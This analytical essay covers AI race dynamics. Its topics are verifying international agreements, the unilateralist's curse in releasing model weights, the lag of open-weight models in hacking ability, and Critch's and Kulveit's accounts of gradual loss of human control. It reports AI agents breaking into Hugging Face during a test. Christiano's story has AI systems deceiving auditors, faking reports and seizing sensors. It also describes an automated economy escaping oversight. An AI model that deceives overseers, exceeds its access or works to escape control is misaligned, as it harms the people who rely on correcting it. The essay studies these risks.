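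Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel limits what either country may build, but the channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. China would need some reason to believe this, and a record of honest reports about smaller incidents might provide one.

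Binding promises would need more checking, and what the states had to check would depend on the promise.

| Promise | What each state would have to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| To report serious incidents | Whether the reports are true and complete | An honest report might reveal a secret project |
| To test systems before using them | Whether the tests were adequate and covered the system in use | Inspectors could learn how to copy the system |
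| To stay below a limit on training or capability | How much computing power training uses, and what the result can do | Better algorithms achieve more with the same chips |
| To have no undeclared projects | Whether any large data centre is missing from the list | Developers might spread training over many small sites |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that large groups of chips will remain fairly easy to monitor, and that a central research problem is how to verify compliance without revealing secrets. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives another reason to limit what inspectors reveal. Inspections could make the race worse if close rivals learn exactly how close they are and can respond only by going faster. To avoid this, inspectors could report only whether a state was within the limit, not how far ahead or behind it was.

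States may also need an incentive to accept limits. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes last without outside enforcement. Similarly, under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

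If self-interest is not enough to make states keep an agreement, they need penalties, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions. Sanctions take time to work, and a state that had gained lasting dominance over all others could ignore them. An agreement would therefore need a way to detect violations early enough for the other side to respond before the violator gained that dominance.

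## When the least cautious actor decides for everyone

Developers and states in a race take risks to get ahead of one another. But even actors that share the same aims and do not mind who succeeds can take a harmful step. If any of them can take it alone and nobody can undo it, it happens as soon as one of them judges it worthwhile. The most optimistic actor then decides for everyone, and that actor is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse.

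One of their examples is the spread of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them before 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, an outcome that everyone else's restraint had only delayed.

### Five labs and one release

Suppose five labs have built similar AI systems, and any of them could release its system for anyone to download. The release has a true value of −1, counting the gains and losses to everyone, so no lab should go ahead. But the labs do not know the true value. Each estimates it with a normally distributed random error (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and releases its system if the estimate is above 0.

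A lab releases by mistake only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 0.16. If the errors are independent, all five labs hold back with probability 0.84^5, or about 0.42. The probability that at least one of them releases is therefore

1 − 0.84^5 ≈ 0.58.

No lab in this example is selfish or biased, and each is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But the highest of their five estimates is on average 1.16 above the true value, so here the highest estimate tends to be slightly positive. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

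The chance of a mistaken release rises with the number of labs and falls if their errors are correlated. Some correlation is likely, since labs read the same research and use similar tests.

| Number of labs | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% |

In most of the race models, extra competitors add risk because each developer takes less care. Here they add risk even if no developer takes less care.

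Correlated errors lower the figures because labs are more often wrong together, but this also means fewer labs will object when one is about to make a mistake. Shared evidence is more useful if it makes the errors smaller. If better tests halved the standard deviation of the errors, the chance that at least one of five labs released by mistake would fall from 58 to 11 per cent, even if the errors were independent.

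Self-interest makes the problem worse. If a release also earned a lab a private benefit worth 0.5, the lab would go ahead whenever its estimate was above −0.5. The chance of at least one release among five labs would then be 84 per cent.

### Which decisions about AI fit

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, fits the example closely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains why developers cannot take back a release. People can remove the safeguards, copy the model and run it on private systems that nobody monitors. AISI also lists benefits, including privacy, low cost and safety research that requires access to the weights. Well-meaning developers can therefore disagree about whether a particular release would do more good than harm.

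The Chinese company Z.ai faced this choice in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it had delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with selected security partners and then released it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills. In October, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

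This shows that one company's decision can make a dangerous ability widely available. The release may not have been a mistake, because defenders can use the model too. The case is weak evidence of the unilateralist's curse, since Z.ai had commercial reasons to release the model whether or not it believed the public would benefit.

The same problem arises when several people could publish a dangerous method. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. An AI researcher who found a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards could likewise publish it and so decide for everyone else who had found it and kept quiet. But openness about AI research can also slow a race, so the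 danger depends on what someone publishes.

Starting a risky training run fits the model less well. A developer can stop a run, so the step becomes irreversible only if the system escapes control or causes lasting damage first. Bostrom and his co-authors also assume that the value of a step does not depend on who takes it, but a careful lab's training run may be much safer than a careless one's. A second training run also brings another chance of disaster, whereas releasing the same information twice changes little. The example with five labs could therefore understate the danger from training.

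### How soon others can decide

A leading lab that withholds a system can prevent its release only until another developer builds something similar. The lag between closed models and the open-weight models that match them gives a rough idea of how long that takes.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. Estimates for individual models are uncertain. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, but its interval of 148.4 to 159.3 includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

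For hacking skills, AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. AISI also did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

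AISI's estimate does not show that the lag will keep shrinking. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, and AISI does not predict whether open models will match them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October, of a six- to seven-month lag in hacking. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the difference between their figures does not show a trend.

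The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test, which cannot have leaked into the training data. Estimates that rely on public tests may therefore make the lag look too short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, which puts the leading open model only 93 days behind on 3 December.

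These figures measure when someone released a comparable open model. Another lab may have built an equally capable system earlier and kept it private, so the lag can overstate how long the leader's choice is the only one that matters.

A release also gives many more people the chance to cause harm themselves, though not everyone who downloads a large model can run it. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes and that one recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open models that fit on a single chip are much weaker, but in August 2025 Epoch estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier AI's performance within a year or less. A company or government could therefore use a new ability long before most individuals could.

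### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which people who act for the common good, and could each take or block a step alone, should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

The first is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes the evidence is itself the dangerous information.

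The second approach requires no communication. Each actor asks what the step would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group. Suppose the true values of possible steps vary around 0 as much as the estimates vary around the truth. An actor on its own should act on any estimate above 0. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. This calculation assumes that everyone knows roughly how many others could act and follows the same rule.

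The third is to leave the decision to the group or to someone it has chosen. Members can still disagree, as long as they do not act on their disagreement. The table compares these approaches for five labs with independent errors, when a release is harmful (a true value of −1) and when it is beneficial (+1).

| Rule | Chance that a harmful release happens | Chance that a beneficial release happens |
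|---|---|---|
| Any lab may act on its own estimate | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One lab, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each lab acts only on an estimate above about 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| The labs act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Every lab must agree | Less than 0.1% | 42% |

Voting and averaging work well here because independent errors tend to cancel out. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging leaves a 10 per cent chance of a harmful release, compared with 1 per cent if they are independent. A panel of experts who all rely on the same safety test therefore offers less protection than its size suggests.

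Scientists have made collective decisions of this kind. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California. Later, after two studies raised fears about biological weapons, journal editors agreed to screen papers for potential misuse.

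To make a similar decision about AI, people would need to settle who gets a vote. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that counting only those able to take a step can bias the result, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have developed the ability. A vote among frontier labs would leave out researchers who refused to build frontier systems and everyone else who would bear the risk. Following national law only moves the problem to governments, since the most permissive country can allow what all the others forbid. A developer can also defeat a vote by refusing to accept the outcome, unless someone can stop that developer.

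### The case against conforming

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, objects that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of losing funding or going to prison. It argues that a general duty to defer would add to this pressure and obstruct progress. Its examples of people who did good by acting against prevailing opinion include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It also argues that where caution matters most, as with weapons, people already understand the dangers and well-meaning individuals cause little of the harm.

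Bostrom and his co-authors accept part of this objection. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have stopped him. A wider vote that included the public might have supported him. The paper also suggests that people may remember dissenters who were right better than those who did damage. Even if acting alone has done more good than harm, this may be because other pressures made people too timid, and those pressures could be weaker in a field that rewards being first.

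*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives a better guide to when the principle should apply. Armstrong argues that institutions often correct individual optimism. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to detect the danger. The curse matters most where such checks are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Armstrong thought that future AI would belong to all three groups. Some governments have since introduced rules for frontier developers, but nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

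An employee who tells a regulator that a system is dangerous gives others information and leaves the decision to them, while someone who publishes the weights takes it away from them. A duty of silence would also weaken collective decisions, since votes and averages work best when people form their own views. One commenter on the LessWrong post put this as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." The principle of conformity is therefore a reason not to release a dangerous system alone, but a much weaker reason to keep quiet about the danger.

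### When one actor can block

When a step needs everyone's consent, the error reverses, because the most pessimistic actor can block it. If five labs must all agree to a step with a true value of +1, the chance that at least one wrongly objects is again 58 per cent. Bostrom and his co-authors compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions, though a veto may reflect national interest more than mistaken judgement. Armstrong notes that the correction also reverses, so an actor that could block a step alone should raise its estimate of the benefits.

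A veto makes most sense for a step that could not be undone if harmful but could still be taken later if beneficial. This may be true of releasing a very dangerous model, but it is much less true of urgent protective measures, such as a joint pause after a serious incident.

If a pause requires every developer to agree, the least worried developer can veto it. Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down if every rival did the same had this weakness. The least cautious developer could then wrongly release a system that others would withhold and wrongly block a pause that they wanted. For a pause with a true value of +1, letting four of the five labs decide for all would raise the chance of starting it from 42 to 82 per cent, but someone would need the power to make the fifth comply.

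## How competition could remove people from control

People might lose control through thousands of small decisions, as one company after another hands work to AI because its competitors already have. The release of a dangerous model, by contrast, is a single identifiable step that someone with enough authority could stop. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several ways this handover of work could end in human extinction without any single person, company or AI system being the cause. "Multipolar" describes a world in which several actors hold powerful AI and none dominates.

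### A walk to a restaurant

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" (RAAP) for a process that tends to reach the same result whichever actors carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the rest keep going and that person catches up. It is also agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times, and whoever is in front tends to choose the route.

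Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company may not prevent a disaster if others take its place. Changing the conditions under which they all compete could even be easier, just as the easiest way to keep one person away from a restaurant is sometimes to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

A robust process usually has a control loop that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does when someone opens a window. In an economy, companies that produce faster and at lower cost grow, and the others shrink. A race to the bottom on safety works similarly, since a company that keeps its standards falls behind. Critch adds that some of these processes are useful. He supports a proposal to have providers of AI regulation compete, which might help rules keep up with the technology.

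Critch tells one story in several versions, all ending with people losing control, to show that the details matter little. AI replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate themselves instead of losing their business to digital currencies. But because Critch wrote the endings, the stories explain the concept without showing that any real process is robust. Better evidence would come from industries that automated in different orders and under different rules, and still ended up with equally little human control.

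Under this idea, the companies involved are still responsible. Critch says such a disaster can be described by its actors or by the pressure on them, much as the human body can be described by its chemistry or its biology. Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving every AI system a strong preference for keeping people safe and in charge, and the second suggests reducing the pressure to produce.

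### The production web

Critch and Russell retell Critch's main story, which begins with software that advises managers. The software soon manages staff directly, and one company develops a version that can do engineering work, including improving the management software. Goods become cheaper, life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay.

Automated companies in mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing then trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that can keep operating without outside inputs. Their AI systems have learned from imitating business leaders to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Auditors cannot follow the records, and even board members cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that the companies are harmful, people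 depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out. In the best ending, people shut the web down and endure decades of hardship, possibly including famine.

Critch and Russell summarise the story in four steps:

1. AI spreads while it benefits its users.
2. Competition leads institutions to hand control to AI, so that they can work faster and trade with other fast institutions.
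3. People cannot agree when, or how much, to slow down.
4. The automated companies form a closed loop and no longer need to serve people in order to produce.

#### Useful automation spreads

AI can spread this way only if it does managers' and engineers' work well enough to be worth buying, and if any harm is small or slow enough that customers keep using it. It could spread this way even without competition, since a monopolist would also automate to save money.

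Figures on how many companies use AI agents are relevant only to this step. They do not show how much authority a company has given up, because a company whose staff approve every action counts the same as one whose staff approve none. They also do not show whether the company automated because of a rival, or whether it could return the work to its staff.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that a company can delegate more to AI agents than it effectively supervises, since OpenAI took a week to find out that its own agents were probably responsible. But the attack happened during one company's internal test, and OpenAI was still able to stop the agents.

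#### Fast companies prefer fast partners

The second step happens only if human approval slows a company enough for its customers or trading partners to care. Suppose an AI system can agree to a contract in a minute, while a human approver takes a day. Two automated companies can then close a deal in a minute, but if either keeps its approver, the deal takes a day. A company therefore gains little speed by automating while its partners still rely on human approvers.

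Suppose fast deals would be worth 10 to a company if all its partners had automated, and proportionally less if only some had. Suppose also that giving up human approval would cost the company 3 in extra mistakes. The company would then gain from automating once more than 30 per cent of its partners had, and each further company that automated would increase the pressure on the rest. If automation also saved the company 1 on its internal work, the threshold would be 20 per cent. If it saved more than 3, the company would automate even if none of its partners had.

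If automation spreads only after the number of companies using it passes a threshold, an industry in which few companies have automated can stay that way without any rule. Otherwise, somebody has to require every company to get human approval. The process is therefore much harder to stop in some industries than in others.

Companies can also leave routine contracts to software and have people decide the large or unusual ones. In Critch and Russell's story, companies that insist on human workers quickly fail because they cannot match their rivals' prices. A commenter on Critch's post argued that big companies can survive for a long time without being efficient, and that customers may object to automation. Quick failure is plausible for companies selling steel or electricity, but less so for services in which customers value dealing with a person.

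#### People cannot agree when to stop

The third step requires the benefits to be obvious and the harm hard to prove. In Critch's stories, cheap goods make it hard to bring a case against the companies, because American antitrust cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off. In the version with automated banks, some countries use looser rules to attract companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their rules or lose influence. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

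Critch and Russell compare the AI industry to the oil and tobacco industries, which people created and then struggled to regulate. The comparison gives some reason for hope, because many countries eventually restricted smoking. But they had decades to do so, and smokers could not make the damage permanent for everyone else. The production web is more dangerous only if it becomes impossible to stop before people agree to stop it. Critch and Russell expect AI companies to act much faster than oil companies, which would leave less time to agree.

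#### A loop that does not need people

The last step is the most physically demanding. Machines would have to mine materials, generate power, and build and repair other machines without human help. Critch and Russell point out that nature already has production cycles that do not involve people. Algae, for instance, grow on sunlight and materials from the sea, and some release toxins that harm swimmers. Critch and Russell also mention ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and so have to protect the trees. People who relied on AI for everything could similarly have to protect it.

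Even a complete loop, in which companies no longer need human workers or customers, would not be enough to remove people from control. The companies would have lost two reasons to serve people, but they would still have owners and laws to obey. A farm that could run itself, for example, would still belong to the farmer, who could sell it. Tax authorities could still collect from it, and a court could still close it. The argument is incomplete without an explanation of how these controls fail.

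### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. The first is that people control them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to take part. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

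In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and workers' pay has stayed near 60 per cent of output for over a century. People earn money by working, and companies make what people will buy with it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, as calculators did with arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI could do nearly all work that requires thinking, there might not be enough other work for them. Kulveit and colleagues add that the decline in human work could start early, because workers and employers have less reason to invest in training for jobs they expect AI to take.

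States depend on people for taxes, soldiers, officials and obedience to the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights, and that it helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Cultures depend on people to pass on ideas and customs. Customs that badly damaged a community tended to disappear with it, which limited the harm they could do. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas by themselves. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in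 other companies' systems. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm. It is also weak evidence of a culture independent of people, because people found it interesting and did much to spread it.

Replacing people in one of these systems makes it harder for them to control the others.

| System | What it needs from people now | What could replace them | What people lose elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
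| Economy | Work and spending | AI workers, and trade between automated companies | Money and the threat of strikes, which give workers political influence |
| State | Taxes, officials, soldiers, obedience | Taxes on AI profits, automated administration | A government with reason to protect wages and open debate |
| Culture | People who create ideas and pass them on | AI-generated content and AI companions | The shared understanding they need to organise as voters or consumers |

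For example, a government might tax automation to protect jobs. Companies that profit from automation would then have a reason to influence politicians and public opinion, and the money to do it. If they succeeded, they would automate more and have more money for the next campaign, while workers would have fewer resources to oppose them. Kulveit and colleagues use this argument to answer the objection that people would notice the problem and stop it.

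People might become richer even as their influence declined. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to disaster in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer pay for what they need to survive. It recommends managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's needs are met. A guaranteed income could prevent this kind of absolute disempowerment, but people would then depend on whoever paid it and might have little power to object if the payments stopped.

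The argument probably overstates how much people's influence depends on their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies often treat them generously because they vote. Oil-rich states are roughly comparable to governments that need little from their citizens. Many are authoritarian, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can therefore outlast some of the incentives that helped create them. But neither example is close to the case Kulveit and colleagues fear, because pensioners and Norwegians live in societies that still depend on human workers, officials and soldiers.

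### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He finds that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Jedlička prefers an image from Alex Roland's work on military technology, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

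In Jedlička's account, people respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise against it before it does. Some may resist because they feel their freedom is under threat, while others may become attached to AI systems and defend them. Countries may also respond differently. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt break in society caused by expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives.

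This criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. But they show only that it would face obstacles, not that it would fail. Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed, and some of his mechanisms could make matters worse. For example, if countries take different paths, those that restrict AI may fall behind those that do not.

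Timing helps reconcile the two accounts. Workers can threaten to strike only while employers need them, so resistance would be most effective early, when the danger is hardest to demonstrate. In the Pew poll, most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly, but that unease may not lead them to organise.

Another reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people with well-aligned AI could ask it how to stay in control. In online discussion of the paper, a defender of its argument asked who would be asking the AI. Aligned AI could protect whoever already controlled it. It might recognise that citizens were losing power and still refuse to help them change their government, because its developer or the government had told it not to.

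### Why a company would harm its owners

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more basic objection in the comments on Critch's post. He asked why a company run by AI systems aligned with its shareholders would stop benefiting them. Such a company, he argued, could automate fully, trade as fast as its rivals and still pay out its profits. If oxygen or food ran short, its AI would take into account the owners' need to breathe and eat. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story must be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their owners did not intend.

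The story's text supports him. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", shaped by training on productive business practices, and nobody chose them for their benefit to people.

Critch replied with a more detailed example. At first, an automated chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board insists. Boards at other companies do the same. Each wishes the others would stop, but they can't arrange this, partly because of antitrust law. The company drifts away from what its owners want even though the AI obeys its instructions throughout.

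Christiano considers this AI plainly misaligned, because it serves its owner only when the owner can check and otherwise takes actions it knows will lead to the owner's death. Alignment research tries to prevent exactly this behavior. An aligned system would not betray an owner who stopped checking.

Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree and warned against treating almost perfect alignment as perfect. If every decision preserved 99.99 per cent of what people cared about, practically nothing would be left after a million decisions. But this assumes that the losses multiply and that nobody corrects them. The result could be very different if an AI noticed the drift and tried to reverse it.

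### What caution costs

The other part of the disagreement is how quickly companies that care about people lose ground to those that do not. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. He imagined an economy in which people save and invest 99 per cent of their income on average, while one owner saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is only about 31 per cent, which strengthens his point.

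The share of the economy that a cautious owner keeps depends on how much caution slows the growth of their wealth. If that wealth grows at a fraction *k* of the economy's average rate, then after the economy has grown by a factor *G*, the owner keeps *G*^(*k* − 1) of the original share.

| Owner's growth rate compared with the average | Part of the original share left after tenfold growth | After 10,000-fold growth |
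|---|---|---|
| 96% (Christiano's example) | 91% | 69% |
| 90% | 79% | 40% |
| 75% | 56% | 10% |
| 50% | 32% | 1% |

Christiano's first row counts only what people consume. Critch agreed that supporting people costs little in the long run, but thought that cautious companies would be at a larger disadvantage early on, because they need time and effort to coordinate and keep people in charge. If human oversight halved a company's growth, its owners would end up in the last row. They would still be 100 times richer than at the start, so the slower growth alone would be relative disempowerment. But if the price of land rose as fast as the economy, they could afford only a hundredth as much land as before.

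A cautious owner could avoid the handicap by buying shares in the fastest companies. Critch replied that this is how the failure could happen, because cautious people would then be funding companies that pursue only growth. This raises Christiano's question again, since those companies would still owe their profits to shareholders, and an aligned company would pay them.

Critch also suggested that the parts of rival societies devoted to production might cooperate better than the societies as a whole, because a simple goal is easier to agree on. Christiano asked for an example and argued that an American manufacturer that gave its best methods to a Chinese competitor would lose money, and that competition would favour companies that sold their methods instead. Critch answered that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. They might, but aligned companies could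 make the same bargain, so this does not explain why companies that ignore people would outcompete aligned ones.

### Three different dangers

The dispute is easier to judge if three cases are kept apart.

| Case | What goes wrong | What competition contributes | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems | AI pursues goals its owners do not share | Owners deploy it anyway and check it less | Alignment research, better monitoring |
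| Aligned systems serving narrow interests | AI helps its owners at other people's expense | Companies that spare outsiders earn less | Taxes, liability, wider ownership, political rights |
| Aligned systems whose owners cannot coordinate | Each owner gets what it asked for, and all dislike the result | It creates the trap | Verified agreements, common rules |

#### Misaligned systems

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes how the first case might develop. In this scenario, AI runs factories, investments and defence, and people can now judge its decisions only by their results. Some systems cheat. For example, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a fraud, and an AI-run factory conspires with its auditors to report sales that never happened. People respond by penalising any deception they later discover and adding more cameras, audits and sensors.

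These measures work for years, but they train AI to make sure nothing ever looks wrong. Machines also build and maintain the sensors, and people cannot tell real warnings from false ones. Eventually the AI systems take over the sensors and data centres and stop anyone who tries to intervene. The records still show a perfect world, even though people are dead or powerless.

Every important system in this story is misaligned, because it is optimizing for good reports instead of good results. People know that they are losing their understanding of the economy and could shut it down, but competition discourages them, because a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Christiano presents the story as deliberately pessimistic, in that alignment is harder, and society more competent, than he expects. He thinks it would be much less frightening if AI developed more slowly, since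 people would have longer to solve the problem.

In both this story and the production web, people use AI they cannot fully trust because they would otherwise fall behind. Critch agreed with a reader who suggested that solving either the alignment problem or the coordination problem would make both stories much less plausible. The two men disagreed mainly about which problem more researchers should work on.

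#### Narrow interests

Christiano's question has much less force in the second case, because people can lose out without any company acting against its shareholders. Most people depend on wages. If a company's owners wanted to replace their workers, AI that did exactly what the owners wanted would leave those workers without an income. Citizens can likewise lose out if a government's AI systems loyally help it ignore them. Much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument can therefore hold even if alignment research succeeds.

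Another commenter on Critch's post pointed out that shareholders can suffer too, because a company can raise its share price by polluting the town where some of them live. An AI told to maximise the share price would be following its instructions if it did the same. Governments have familiar ways to deal with externalities like this, as long as they keep the power and the will to use them. Christiano himself accepted that AI could create or worsen many existential risks besides misalignment.

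#### Owners who cannot coordinate

Critch most wanted to add the third case, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma between two labs. Each company's board might prefer that all companies keep people in charge, yet gain by removing people from control of its own company, whatever the others did. The boards would have the same incentives even if each had AI that served it perfectly.

It might, however, make an agreement easier to reach. A commenter noted that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for more than $54 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion at the time. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that uncontrolled competition was about to kill them. These governments are few enough to bargain and rich enough to afford slowing down, and they have so far avoided a nuclear war.

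The same commenter conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, and that the argument would fail if small companies or countries could match the major powers. The second concession looks more important now that leading open models trail closed ones by only a few months, although matching a model is much easier than matching a superpower's army or factories.

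Automated chief executives might also propose an agreement. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new AI whose top priority is to enforce a treaty, regardless of later orders. That could end the race, but people would have to give up control over this AI, so they would need to be very sure it was aligned.

Critch remained more worried. In the 2021 discussion he put the chance at 10 per cent or more that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent at most. He said both figures had fallen considerably in three years, because researchers were discussing the dangers more openly and governments had begun to press for regulation. Both figures are personal judgements that do not come from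 a model or data set.

Christiano's argument about extinction is more convincing than Critch's. For well-aligned systems to cause extinction, owners would have to fail to coordinate even when their own advisers told them that they would die. Critch's case is stronger for less extreme outcomes, in which people lose influence they would have liked to keep, because the danger is harder to see, no owner's life is at stake, and many owners may be content with the result.

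### When people have no time to react

People could also lose control for a few minutes when automated systems respond to one another faster than anyone can follow, as happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators found that major stock indexes, already down more than 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

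The regulators traced the crash to a large trader that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling speed according to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. One company's order therefore mattered more than Critch and Russell's description of the crash suggests, though other companies' programs made its effect much worse.

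An automatic rule helped to end the crash by pausing trading in the futures for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Every trader had to obey the pause, so none lost business by waiting. Markets can impose such a rule because all trades pass through a few exchanges that can reverse them. Most of an automated economy would have no equivalent, and some actions, such as missile strikes, cannot be reversed.

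Critch's "flash war" scenario shows what could happen without such safeguards. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to retaliate massively if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In another, people make the final decision but have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. The human decision adds little protection, because the people have no other information and are not allowed to question the report.

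A false alarm in 1983 suggests that human discretion matters. A Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong. He had time to think and was willing to distrust the machine. A state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might remove both safeguards to make its threat to retaliate more credible.

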